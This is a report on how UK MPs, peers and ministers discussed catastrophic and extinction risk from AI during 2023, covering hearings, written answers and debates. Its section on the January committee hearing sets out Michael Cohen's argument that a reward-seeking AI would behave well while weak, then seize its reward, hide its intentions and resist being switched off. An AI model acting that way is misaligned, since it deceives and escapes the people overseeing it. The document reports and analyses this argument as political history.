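# How the UK Parliament discussed catastrophic and extinction risk from AI in 2023

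## Parliament, ministers and the language of AI risk at the start of 2023

The UK Parliament consists of the House of Commons, which has 650 elected members (MPs), and the House of Lords, whose members (peers) are mostly appointed for life. Government ministers sit in one House or the other and answer there for their departments. In 2023 members of both Houses discussed whether artificial intelligence might kill everyone or leave humans without control of their future, a question researchers had debated for years. In January a witness told a committee of MPs that AI "could kill everyone". By November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had talked about extinction in a prepared speech, and his Conservative government was hosting an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. To tell whether members pushed ministers in this direction, followed them or opposed them,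 one has to know who said what and when, and what any of it could oblige a minister to do.

### How a subject reaches Parliament

A backbencher, a member who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson, can most easily raise a subject by asking a question about it. In the Commons, ministers take oral questions for an hour on most sitting days, but each department comes up only once every five sitting weeks, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024). The Prime Minister answers every Wednesday at midday. In the Lords, oral questions go to the government as a whole, according to UK Parliament's page on question time, so a peer with a question about AI need not wait for the technology department's turn. When something has just happened, an MP can also ask the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, to grant an urgent question, which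 brings a minister to the chamber that day.

Written answers to parliamentary questions show a department's position on a particular date, because officials draft them and a minister approves them. An MP should get a reply within five working days, or on a named day if they request one, and a peer can expect one within 14 days, according to UK Parliament. Ministers may decline to answer if finding the information would cost too much (the 2024 guide put the limit at £850) or if disclosure would harm the public interest. The Ministerial Code requires their answers to be accurate and truthful, but doesn't oblige them to agree with the questioner. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should expect to offer their resignation.

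Debates let members speak at greater length. The Backbench Business Committee, made up of MPs, has 35 days in each session (roughly a year) to allocate to MPs who request debates, including 27 days in the main chamber. The sponsoring MP opens, others speak, and a minister replies once at the end, typically for ten minutes. Some of these debates end in a vote on a motion that takes a position, but the vote does not bind the government. Others are held on a motion that the House "has considered" a matter, which commits nobody to anything. A single MP can also secure a half-hour adjournment debate at the end of the day, in which a minister must reply and there is no vote.

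The Lords have their own version, the motion to take note. According to UK Parliament's *Motion to take note*, the mover must word it neutrally, and the House debates the subject without making a decision. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), used this form for the Lords debate on advanced AI of 24 July 2023, asking peers to take note of the technology's development, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. Peers usually agree to such motions without a vote, so the debates produce speeches but no count of peers' opinions.

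Select committees work more slowly and in more depth. They are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that choose a subject, question witnesses in public and publish a report. They can order private citizens to attend, but not members of either House, and ministers appear by convention. The government also replies to reports by convention, usually within about two months, and may reject every recommendation.

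Members can also raise a subject while debating a bill about something else. The Conservative MP Damian Collins did this in 2023 during a debate on a data protection bill. He cited an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Legislation, if it passes, is the only method on this list that legally binds a minister. The others get a minister to attend or to reply on the record.

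### Three sizes of risk, and the trouble with counting words

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes cases where people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the risk that AI leads to the death of all humans. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, but short of extinction. An example is a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen that kills ten million people.

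Most arguments for the larger risks depend on AI much more general than any that existed in 2023. In its briefing for the July debate, the House of Lords Library (2023) described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to undertake any intellectual task that a human can. A superintelligence would do nearly every task better than people can. In a more recent briefing, the Library explained that loss of control might become existential depending on the system's powers and objectives, with the worst cases involving an AI that has been given, or has seized, control of weapons or financial systems. The experts it cited disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

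Members had no settled vocabulary for AI risk. The 2023 briefing reproduced a futurist's list of fifteen risks from AI, which put existential risk last, after loss of human connection and unintended consequences. Parliament's science office, POST, did not publish *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an explainer with an appendix of definitions, until 14 December, six weeks after the summit.

"Existential" is an especially ambiguous word, because people also use it to mean "very important" or "very large". In the autumn of 2023, the chair of a Lords committee questioned Phil Blunsom, an Oxford computer scientist and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she asked him for a sense of the debate between "the limited nature of risk" from these models and "the existential risk". There, the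 word means little more than the high end of a scale of risk. She was asking where the technology belonged on that scale, and made no claim about the end of humanity. A search of the record for "existential risk" would still count her question the same way as a peer using the phrase to predict extinction. It would also miss an MP who never used the word but warned that AI might wipe us out.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the proceedings of 80 countries' legislatures, without separating those about risk from the rest. The United Kingdom had the most in 2023, with 405 of the 2,175 worldwide, or nearly a fifth. The United States followed with 240 and Australia with 227. The United Kingdom also had the most from 2016 to 2023, with 1,490.

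For an earlier edition, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched Hansard, the official report of debates, covering both chambers, Westminster Hall (the Commons' second debating room) and committees. It counted the full phrase "artificial intelligence" but not the abbreviation "AI". Repeated uses in one speech counted as one mention, but a member who used the phrase again after another speaker was counted again. If the same rules applied for 2023, 405 is a count of remarks, and a low one, because many members just said "AI" by then. The totals also change between editions. In Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the following edition, the world figure for 2023 had dropped to 1,557, across 75 countries.

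*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyses 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments, including the UK's, between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used multilingual word lists to find candidate AI speeches, then had a language model code what each speaker said about AI and work. Across all 33 parliaments, candidate AI speeches rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Parties in government tended to present AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties tended to emphasise threat and regulation. But the study is about jobs and covers only lower-house debates, which leaves out the Lords and every select committee. No one seems to have published a count showing whether extinction risk divides members in the same way, so any judgement about Westminster in 2023 has to rest on reading named transcripts.

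### Before 2023

Parliament had examined AI before 2023. A Lords select committee chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, studied it in 2017 and 2018 and published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. Most of the report dealt with jobs, data, bias and the state of British industry, but the committee also proposed five principles for an ethical code, the last of which was that AI should never hold the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". On 25 May 2022 peers debated a follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, which returned to public trust, skills and the coordination of policy across government.

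The Commons Science and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released at the end of November. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the inquiry's publications up to the final report of 28 May 2024. The committee asked for evidence on how well existing rules worked, how to make automated decisions open to challenge, which body should regulate AI, and what Britain could learn from other countries. Witnesses introduced the subject of extinction three months into the inquiry.

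The National AI Strategy of September 2021 had already said, in passing, that the government took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from those of people. Little followed from this in public.

### What ministers said, and when

The dates below are for comparison with members' speeches. Two entries come from outside government and are included because both ministers and members were reacting to them.

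- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, dated its open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.
- 29 March: the UK government published its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed a central unit to monitor risks that fall between regulators, including "high impact but low probability" ones. They gave two examples: "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks.
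- 24 May: Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), recorded a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a single sentence with hundreds of signatures beneath it, including those of the three executives who had been in Downing Street six days before. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and goes on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, was still quoting it to the Lords in 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a page on a site that reproduces Hansard, shows.
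- 7 June: the government announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn.
- 26 October: in a speech in London a week before the summit, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence. He also told people not to lose sleep over it, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and said the government would not rush to regulate.

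The White Paper's sentence was an official acknowledgement, but a limited one. It was published a week after the date on the pause letter and presumably drafted before the letter. A researcher quoted it in a response published by CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and called it encouraging. But the sentence appeared in a box about risk assessment, and in the next paragraph ministers explained that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". The unit would identify, assess, prioritise and monitor risks, while existing regulators would apply a set of principles, at least at first without new legislation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Lord Clement-Jones attacked this plan in the Lords as "toothless exhortation". He was objecting that some uses of AI had no regulator at all, not that ministers had underrated the risk of extinction.

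By late May the qualifier "low probability" had gone, and the Downing Street text listed existential threats alongside disinformation. But the text reports a conversation. It does not specify whether the Prime Minister or one of the executives raised the subject, and it does not commit Sunak to believing in the threat. Outsiders still noticed the change of mood. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, told the technology department in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) that a lot had happened since March, and it listed heightened concern about societal-scale risks first among the developments. The Prime Minister did not put the extinction argument to the public at length in his own voice until 26 October, and he hedged it heavily.

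### Led, followed or resisted

Members led if they stressed the risk before ministers did, followed if they stressed it afterwards in similar terms, and resisted if they discounted it or asked ministers to prioritise something else.

There are several possible dates for judging whether a member spoke "before ministers did". A member who called extinction an urgent danger in April 2023 counts as leading, because that went well beyond the White Paper, while one who said the same in mid-November, after Sunak's speech, counts as following. The sentence in the 2021 strategy does not change these dates, because ministers did so little with it, but it is a reason not to credit any MP or peer with introducing the idea to Whitehall. The rule about priorities is a little harsh, because it groups members who accepted the risk but wanted ministers to deal with biased algorithms first with those who dismissed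 it as nonsense.

To keep those two apart, speeches fall into five kinds:

- The member asserts the risk, stating in his or her own voice that AI could end humanity or permanently escape its control.
- The member takes it seriously, as a possibility that deserves work, without vouching for it.
- The member discounts it as remote, speculative or a distraction from present harms.
- The member dismisses or mocks it.
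- The member does not mention it. Silence is not resistance, since a speech about AI in hospitals may have had no occasion to bring extinction up.

This report classifies each statement by what the member meant, whatever words he or she used. It leaves out neutral questions from a chair to a witness, because the chair has taken no position. A speech counts as asserting the risk only once the speaker names extinction or a permanent loss of control, so strong language about AI in general is not enough. Lord Fairfax, for example, opened his speech of 24 July 2023 by calling AI a subject that "arguably now trumps all others in the world in importance" (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023), but someone who expected only economic growth from AI could have said the same.

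## MPs hear the extinction argument, January and February 2023

The Commons committee held the first public hearing of its AI inquiry on 25 January 2023, two months before ministers published the White Paper. When it launched the inquiry the previous October, the committee had not set out to discuss human extinction. Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* reported a particular focus on biased algorithms and on the lack of transparency about where public bodies and companies use AI. The committee's page on the UK Parliament website lists the same concerns, as well as unexplained decisions.

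Some of the written evidence went further. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, and Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning there, sent a joint submission, and the committee made them its first two witnesses. One MP noted at the hearing that they had used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk". Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, co-wrote another submission, on managing extreme risks from AI, which CLTR describes in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. Her scenarios included new biological or chemical weapons, accidental escalation and the undermining of nuclear deterrence, according to the committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The deadline for evidence was 25 November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these submissions were probably not responses to it.

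### From definitions to extinction

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 25 January records that Greg Clark, the chair, began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had suggested for the inquiry. They concerned ethics and transparency, jobs and the economy, and how to protect the public without holding back innovation, and none was about extinction. Clark found them uncannily close to the committee's own questions.

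He then asked Osborne to define AI. Osborne accepted the government's working definition, which was based on adaptiveness and autonomy. But he doubted that anyone would find a single definition to cover the whole field, and advised MPs to judge each application on its merits. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked whether people should be frightened of AI, and later whether it could help decide which prisoners get early parole. Osborne recommended great caution and a human supervisor.

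Dawn Butler, also Labour, asked about bias. Osborne's answer included the first step of the extinction argument, though neither of them treated it that way. He told her that clean data would not be enough, because an AI pursues the goals people state, which may differ from the goals they intend. He gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was rewarded with a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog then rescued another child every other day, until somebody found that it was pushing children in. Butler replied that she was very worried about AI for that reason, then asked about the police.

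Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who had started Parliament's all-party group on AI in 2016, asked for an example of AI replacing workers instead of helping them. Cohen had none, so he pointed to what happened to horses after the combustion engine. He warned that people shouldn't expect to see AI encroach on their work gradually.

Another Conservative, Tracey Crouch, raised the subject when she asked whether anyone knew if or when "transformative AI" would arrive. Cohen preferred the term "superhuman AI", another name for superintelligence. He expected it to arrive if investment continued but had no idea when, and he thought this uncertainty was a reason to prepare for it to come early. Crouch then asked about the risks AI poses to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. Cohen replied that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

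### Cohen's argument

He began with how people train animals. A trainer gives a dog treats for obeying, and the dog learns which actions lead to treats. Developers train AI for long-term tasks in a broadly similar way, using some coded form of positive feedback instead of treats. While the trainer controls the treats, a dog that has learned to obey behaves the same as a dog that has learned to get treats. The difference shows when the dog finds the treat cupboard, because a dog that has learned to get treats can then take them without obeying.

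A dog is weaker than its trainer, so the worst it can do is raid the treat cupboard. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine going into the woods with a bag of treats to train a bear. The bear also wants the treats, but it is strong enough that it would probably take them by force.

Cohen argued that the best plan for an AI which plans ahead is to do what people like, as long as it is too weak to interfere with its own feedback. Once it can gain power in the world and control the feedback itself, the same algorithm leads it to do that instead. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it is stronger.

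In the last step of the argument, people die whether or not the system hates them. If a system were much smarter than people and its only goal were its reward, it would try to make sure that nobody could ever take the reward away. Cohen supposed that it would put as much energy as it could into securing its hold on the reward, which would leave none for humans.

Crouch took this to mean that nothing could be done. Cohen told her that something could, because the argument covers only some kinds of AI. He expected a system that imitates a human to be no more likely to take over the world than that human, and he didn't expect systems that only make predictions to do so either. Neither kind chooses actions to collect a reward, so the analogy with the bear doesn't apply. The exemption is broad, but its limits are unclear. None of the MPs asked whether it covered the model behind ChatGPT. That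 model first learned by predicting text that people had written, which fits the exemption, but OpenAI then trained it further with rewards based on human ratings.

Cohen based his proposal on this exemption. When Crouch asked how anyone could regulate a technology that experts couldn't define, he answered that regulators should target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" rather than try to define AI. These systems choose actions for their distant consequences, using a picture of the world built from data. Nobody can inspect what many capable models have learned about the world, so he wanted rules about the design of the algorithms that produce them. Everything outside the dangerous class could stay legal, which he thought would preserve enormous economic value.

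Cohen's proposal was quite different from Osborne's opening advice to regulate application by application, since Cohen would forbid certain designs whatever their use. Osborne nonetheless endorsed everything Cohen had said, and no MP asked how the two approaches fitted together. Manish Patel, chief executive of the healthcare AI company Jiva.ai, came closest to challenging Cohen later that morning. He said that around 93% of AI practitioners used some form of neural network, and warned that rules written for one technique would stop applying once somebody found a better one. This warning applies less to Cohen's proposal, because he wanted to define dangerous systems by whether they plan over long periods, whatever technique they use.

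### The MPs' objections

Metcalfe was the first to object. He called the scenario a "Terminator" plot and asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen said they absolutely could with today's systems. But something much smarter than people in every domain would presumably avoid raising any alarm while they could still switch it off, and by the time they wanted to, it might have made itself much harder to stop. Metcalfe thought the scenario unrealistic and didn't want to go down "that rabbit hole". He asked instead about repeatability, meaning whether a system reliably does the same thing. Cohen thought that was worth checking in some settings, but said a batch of tests would not help much against a system capable of something truly catastrophic.

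Metcalfe's question about pulling the plug addressed the argument directly, because a system that people can always switch off can't secure its reward. His follow-up was less relevant. He gave no reason to think that a smarter system would overlook the off switch, and Cohen's reasoning had already ruled out the check he suggested, since a system that behaves well while it is weak would pass. He could have challenged Cohen's assumption that the system would outclass people at everything before anyone became suspicious, because a system that was very good at some things and bad at others might raise suspicion early.

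Aaron Bell, another Conservative, questioned the witnesses for longer than anyone else. He compared the concern about AI to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would accidentally end the universe, and asked whether Cohen could realistically see AI becoming a problem of this kind within, say, 30 years. Cohen said yes. Academics had looked closely at the fears about CERN and found them baseless, he said, but when they looked closely at AI, the concern remained. His answer assumed a consensus that the field had not reached, because plenty of AI researchers had considered the same argument and rejected it.

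Cohen was more persuasive when he named the claim he thought people found hardest to accept, that machines could become as good at outwitting humans in geopolitics as they already were in simple games. Minutes earlier, Osborne had given the committee a reason to doubt this. He said games suit AI unusually well because they have explicit rules, plenty of data and usually a complete view of the board, while real decisions offer none of these. Bell asked whether the complexity of the natural world might set a limit. Cohen saw no limit short of the laws of physics, and recalled that people once denied heavier-than-air flight was possible even though birds flew around them.

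Bell also had doubts about regulation, which he said would have to be global and which nobody would be obliged to follow. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that killed everyone when pressed. If every country understood what the button did, Cohen said, there would be no space race to reach it. Osborne compared AI with nuclear weapons, which also offer a strategic advantage and which governments had regulated fairly well for several decades. He said countries might reach similar arrangements for advanced AI if they came to see it as a comparable danger.

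These replies are only partly convincing. Both depend on a shared understanding of the danger, and Bell could fairly have asked where that understanding would come from. The button analogy is also too simple. Nobody gains by pressing the button, whereas each advance in AI brings its developer money or military power, up to and including a fatal one that nobody can identify in advance. In the same session, Osborne told the committee that Google had publicly said it would accept more risk in releasing AI tools because of pressure from OpenAI, and he described an arms race among companies and between the United States and China. Companies that saw AI as such a button would not behave like that. Cohen's point about incentives still holds, though, because states don't need to trust one another to avoid something that each expects to kill its own people.

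The last objection came from Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative and a biologist by training. She reasoned that living things restrain one another by competing for resources, and that an AI that never worried about electricity or rusting pipes would not be restrained in this way. She asked whether regulators could make an AI aware that it depended on such things. Cohen replied that a sufficiently advanced system would work out for itself that a power failure threatened its goals, and would become concerned about it. He was less confident that anyone could write the regulation she had in mind. By his own argument, her remedy could make matters worse, because a system that knows it needs electricity has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power.

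### What Osborne thought AI could do

Bell also asked Osborne how realistic the bleak scenario was. Osborne said it was realistic because AI is an attempt to "bottle what makes humans special". If AI captured what had let humans change the face of the earth, he said, it would threaten them as much as they had threatened other species, "such as the dodo".

Yet Osborne spent much of the session playing down the AI of the day. He said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do. He thought doctors should not use AI for diagnosis immediately and might get more from it in processing letters. He also noted that people had been predicting driverless cars within a year for about seven years. His remarks do not contradict each other, because some described the systems of January 2023 and others described what might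 exist at some point this century. Cohen's forecast was just as wide, with a small chance of something like his scenario within five years and some chance that it would take another 60.

The remarks about capability soon became outdated. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on LessWrong, by December 2026 AI had helped to resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months.

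The morning's second panel, Patel and Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK, had come to talk about business and healthcare. Metcalfe told them that he did "not necessarily buy into" a future in which machines enslave people, but asked how governments should regulate to make sure of avoiding it. Holden said the way to stop the dystopian future was to have better-resourced regulators who co-ordinate with one another, and gave live facial recognition as an example. It is hard to see how this would prevent the scenario Cohen described. In the hearing's last question, Fletcher asked whether every AI that can plan should understand that there is "an existential threat to it", namely humans pulling the plug.

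### How the press told it

About ten of the 96 numbered questions that day dealt with extinction or an AI takeover. About sixteen more covered related subjects such as black boxes, timing and the arms race. The rest were about bias, jobs, hospitals, fraud detection and the design of regulation. Several newspapers and websites reported little except the questions on extinction and takeover.

The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* quoted Cohen at some length on the dog and the treat cupboard. It also misattributed his line about machines outwitting people in geopolitics to Osborne, and turned Osborne's conditional comparison with nuclear weapons into a flat statement that AI is a comparable danger. The headline of Tangermann's *Oxford Scientists Warn AI Could Be More Deadly Than Nuclear Weapons* went further, though neither witness had said "more deadly".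 TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) said humans could do nothing to prevent that outcome unless they regulated AI like nuclear weapons. Cohen had told Crouch that they could prevent it by ruling out certain algorithms, and the nuclear comparison was Osborne's.

The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* quotes a phrase in its headline that is not in the official transcript, where Osborne worries about a technology that "perhaps eliminates all human life". UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023) gives 26 January as the publication date, the same day as TRT World's story, so the first reporters probably worked from the broadcast. The transcribers may have tidied what Osborne said.

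Other reports left out extinction. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* covered the race between companies, the race between countries and the effect on jobs. It quoted Osborne's hopeful remark about nuclear weapons without mentioning the danger that had prompted it. Mumby (2023), in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee Hearing*, wrote up the session for Osborne's Oxford college, which uses the first name Maike. She concentrated on bias and the arms race. She also attributed Cohen's treat cupboard example to Osborne and used it to illustrate a risk of AI "bypassing human intervention", without mentioning deaths. Depending on which report they read, an MP who missed the hearing could have thought that it was all about extinction or that nobody had raised the subject.

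### The companies' turn, 22 February

Four weeks later the committee questioned Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK, Jen Gennai of Google and Adrian Joseph of BT, followed by two senior computer scientists. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February lists 77 numbered questions. Four of these, two from Metcalfe and two from Fletcher, were questions to the companies about something like Cohen's scenario.

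Metcalfe had called the scenario unrealistic in January. In February he told the companies that science fiction tends to become fact, and asked whether they were worried about the future. Milward said he was not, because Microsoft thought of AI as a co-pilot and not an autopilot. Gennai said that Google employed her to worry, but that she was excited as long as there were guardrails. Joseph said he was "uncomfortably excited". Metcalfe complained that they were all talking about the near term. He said an AI might decide that people were hampering its task and remove them from the loop, and asked whether anyone was working to prevent that. Milward suggested lasting principles like those the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry had drawn up for human embryology. Gennai described exercises in imagining future scenarios, and Joseph talked about sector regulators and international collaboration,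 but none of the three said whether an AI could remove people in this way.

Fletcher asked a more exact question, using Cohen's category of "long-term planning algorithms". She said that one smarter than people might conclude that the best way to fulfil a mission was to remove all the cows from the planet, or all the humans, and asked whether anyone knew how to turn it off. Milward said that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. Joseph was not aware of BT building any either, but suggested that regulators define a category of unacceptable risk, which might include Fletcher's example.

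Gennai was the only one to give a reason for not being concerned. She said that humans set an AI's objective, choose its data, and test and monitor it, so it would get out of control only if somebody had designed it to. This doesn't address the problem Osborne had described in January. Whoever rewarded the dog in Paris had also set its objective, and the dog met that objective perfectly. Her point about monitoring is better, but it raises the same issue as Metcalfe's plug, and nobody in the room repeated Cohen's reply to her.

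Osborne had wanted governments to rule out racing and try to gain time, but two members of the government's advisory AI Council gave the committee the opposite advice. Joseph agreed that there was a "massive arms race" and concluded that Britain should invest in large language models of its own so as not to be left behind. Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton University made the same case in the second panel, saying that "now is not the time to stop" and that Britain had to keep its foot on the accelerator.

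No one asked Hall or her fellow witness, Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford, whether AI could cause human extinction. They could have raised it when Bell asked whether the big companies took the risks seriously enough, but both talked mainly about Britain's need for its own computing power and models. Shadbolt disagreed with part of Cohen's case, apparently without meaning to. He called it "a counsel of despair" to accept that AI systems must be black boxes, and suggested learning from how aircraft software is tested. Cohen had based his proposal on the expectation that inspecting the most capable models would fail. A direct exchange between Shadbolt and Cohen might have helped the committee judge whether Cohen's class of forbidden designs was necessary, but they never had one. Fletcher came closest to prompting one when she proposed a set of commandments for AI that would start with "thou shalt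 not kill". Hall liked the idea, and Shadbolt compared it to the early days of medical ethics. Fletcher invited them to send the committee a list.

After that the inquiry went back to its original plan. The witness list in *The governance of artificial intelligence* shows that the hearings from March to May dealt with medicine, education, the creative industries and police use of facial recognition. The list doesn't include Whittlestone or any of the Cambridge researchers on existential risk who had also sent in evidence. Members did not return substantially to the January testimony until they drafted their August report.

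### Who led

Cohen and Osborne asserted the extinction risk in writing and then in person, before any minister had stressed it. The committee deserves some credit for giving them its opening session, and Bell's reference to the "slightly bleaker part" of their evidence shows that members knew what they might hear. But no MP at either hearing personally said that AI could end humanity. Crouch asked neutral questions and Bell asked probing ones. Metcalfe discounted the idea in January, then pressed the companies on it in February without explaining whether he had changed his mind.

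Fletcher has the best claim to have been ahead of ministers, since she took the risk seriously on both occasions and was the only member to put Cohen's specific concern to the companies that might build such systems. When Milward told her that Parliament should deal with the most common problems while keeping an eye on the most extreme, she described the extreme ones as "low likelihood but high risk." Five weeks later the White Paper described existential risk in almost the same terms. The phrase is common in risk management, and there is no sign that officials took it from her. But it does show that the most engaged MP on the committee and the officials drafting government policy held similar views before the open letters of the spring: both considered extinction unlikely but serious.

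## Questions to ministers as the official language changed, March to June 2023

On 29 March 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, sent the White Paper to Greg Clark, whose committee had heard Cohen's argument two months earlier. Donelan (2023) opened *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper* with the "fantastic social and economic benefits" that AI was already bringing, such as better NHS care and safer transport. The next day an MP and a peer tabled questions about the pause letter.

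An MP asked whether the department would respond to the letter calling for a pause by AI laboratories. Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, answered on 17 April, in a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament. He said that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine, that some researchers cited in the letter had apparently raised concerns, and that the letter was not expressly aimed at the UK or any other government. This last point was a weak excuse, because the signatories had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Scully also described the White Paper's central risk unit as "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. That is fair for the letter's requests for better oversight, but he didn't say whether ministers supported a pause.

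The peer asked the Foreign Office what plans it had to seek a six-month pause with partners at the UN Security Council. In its written answer, also dated 17 April, the government repeated that the letter was not aimed at any government and agreed that international collaboration was fundamental, but did not say whether it had any such plans. The government did not mention losing control of AI, the letter's main concern, in either reply.

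Lord Birt, a crossbencher and former director-general of the BBC, asked on 18 April about concerns that companies were selling AI to customers before anyone could fully assess its risks. Viscount Camrose, the junior technology minister in the Lords, replied on 25 April that the government would monitor "'high impact but low probability' risks such as existential risks, or AI biosecurity risks", according to Parallel Parliament. Birt hadn't asked about extinction, and the wording came from the White Paper, but Camrose used the word "existential" in Parliament a month before it appeared in Downing Street's statement.

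MPs could ask about the subject in person on 3 May, when the department answered oral questions. Hansard (2023) lists AI regulation as one of six subjects that morning, before the open round of topical questions. Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023), which reproduces Hansard, records the exchange. Tim Loughton, a Conservative, compared AI with genetic engineering and worried about fraud and the Chinese government. Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the business committee, asked about fake videos in elections, and his Labour colleague Kevin Brennan asked about copyright. Clark wanted Britain to lead on international standards so that it could have the benefits of AI without the harms. Nobody mentioned extinction, including Clark, who had listened to Cohen and Osborne in January. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan, told Loughton that many technologies "can pose a risk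 when in the wrong hands". Her remark covers misuse by criminals and hostile states, but not an AI that nobody can control.

### Lord Birt asks about Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the risk that machines might become more intelligent than people and take control. On 9 May Birt asked what assessment the government had made of concerns from Hinton and other employees of Google and Microsoft that companies were introducing AI before anyone could fully assess the risks.

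In his answer of 22 May, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, Camrose wrote that officials had heard from over 130 stakeholders while preparing the White Paper, and that Britain was working with the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and UNESCO. He described three central functions: scanning for new risks, keeping a register of risks across the economy, and checking whether the regulatory framework worked. He invited comments on the White Paper by 21 June. The only new information was that he and Smith had met Hinton that month "to discuss AI risks and opportunities, and the role of government".

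Birt had asked for an assessment, but Camrose didn't give one. He didn't disclose what Hinton had told the two ministers or whether they had found it convincing. In April, Camrose had named existential risk as an example of what the new functions would monitor. In May he described those functions in more detail but didn't use the word "existential", although Birt had asked about Hinton, the best-known scientist to have warned of such a risk.

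The department's language was not moving steadily towards Downing Street's. Two days before the statement, it was more cautious than it had been in April, even though the question gave the department an obvious opening to use the word "existential". The difference may not mean much, however. Birt asked about the pace at which companies were releasing products and did not mention extinction either time, and the officials who drafted the replies may just have copied different paragraphs of the White Paper.

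### Darren Jones's adjournment debate

That evening Jones opened a half-hour adjournment debate on AI regulation, reproduced in Streetguide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023). He sorted AI into four types. The first followed fixed rules, like the chess computer Deep Blue, and the second, which people already used, learned from data. The third could emulate a human mind. He said some people argued that no such machine existed yet, while others thought ChatGPT showed that one was close. The fourth would be aware of its own existence and at least as capable as people. "Thankfully", he said, this type did not exist as far as he knew.

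He didn't explain why he was thankful. When he turned to the risks, he graded them by what AI was used for:

- Low: finding things on the internet or booking a restaurant.
- Medium: doing the work of a junior solicitor or a journalist, or a student's homework.
- High: facial recognition that wrongly identifies someone as a criminal, help for a terrorist building a bomb, new kinds of cyber-attack, and deepfakes that interfere with elections or fake a kidnapping.

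Jones's list did not include extinction. The bomb and the cyber-attacks might be catastrophic if they were large enough, but Jones grouped them with a mistaken identification. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party, the only other backbencher to speak, asked about hacking.

Jones wanted action on the most advanced systems. He had written to ministers at the end of April asking them to bring together Canada, the United States and, if possible, China to test such systems safely, and he doubted that existing international bodies could build the facilities for this. He called the government's reliance on existing regulators "not fit for purpose". He also welcomed a proposal that OpenAI had published that day for an international body to oversee high-risk AI, and hoped that the body might be based in Britain. The proposal, which was about superintelligence, gave the possibility of existential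 risk as a reason for not waiting, but Jones did not repeat that reason.

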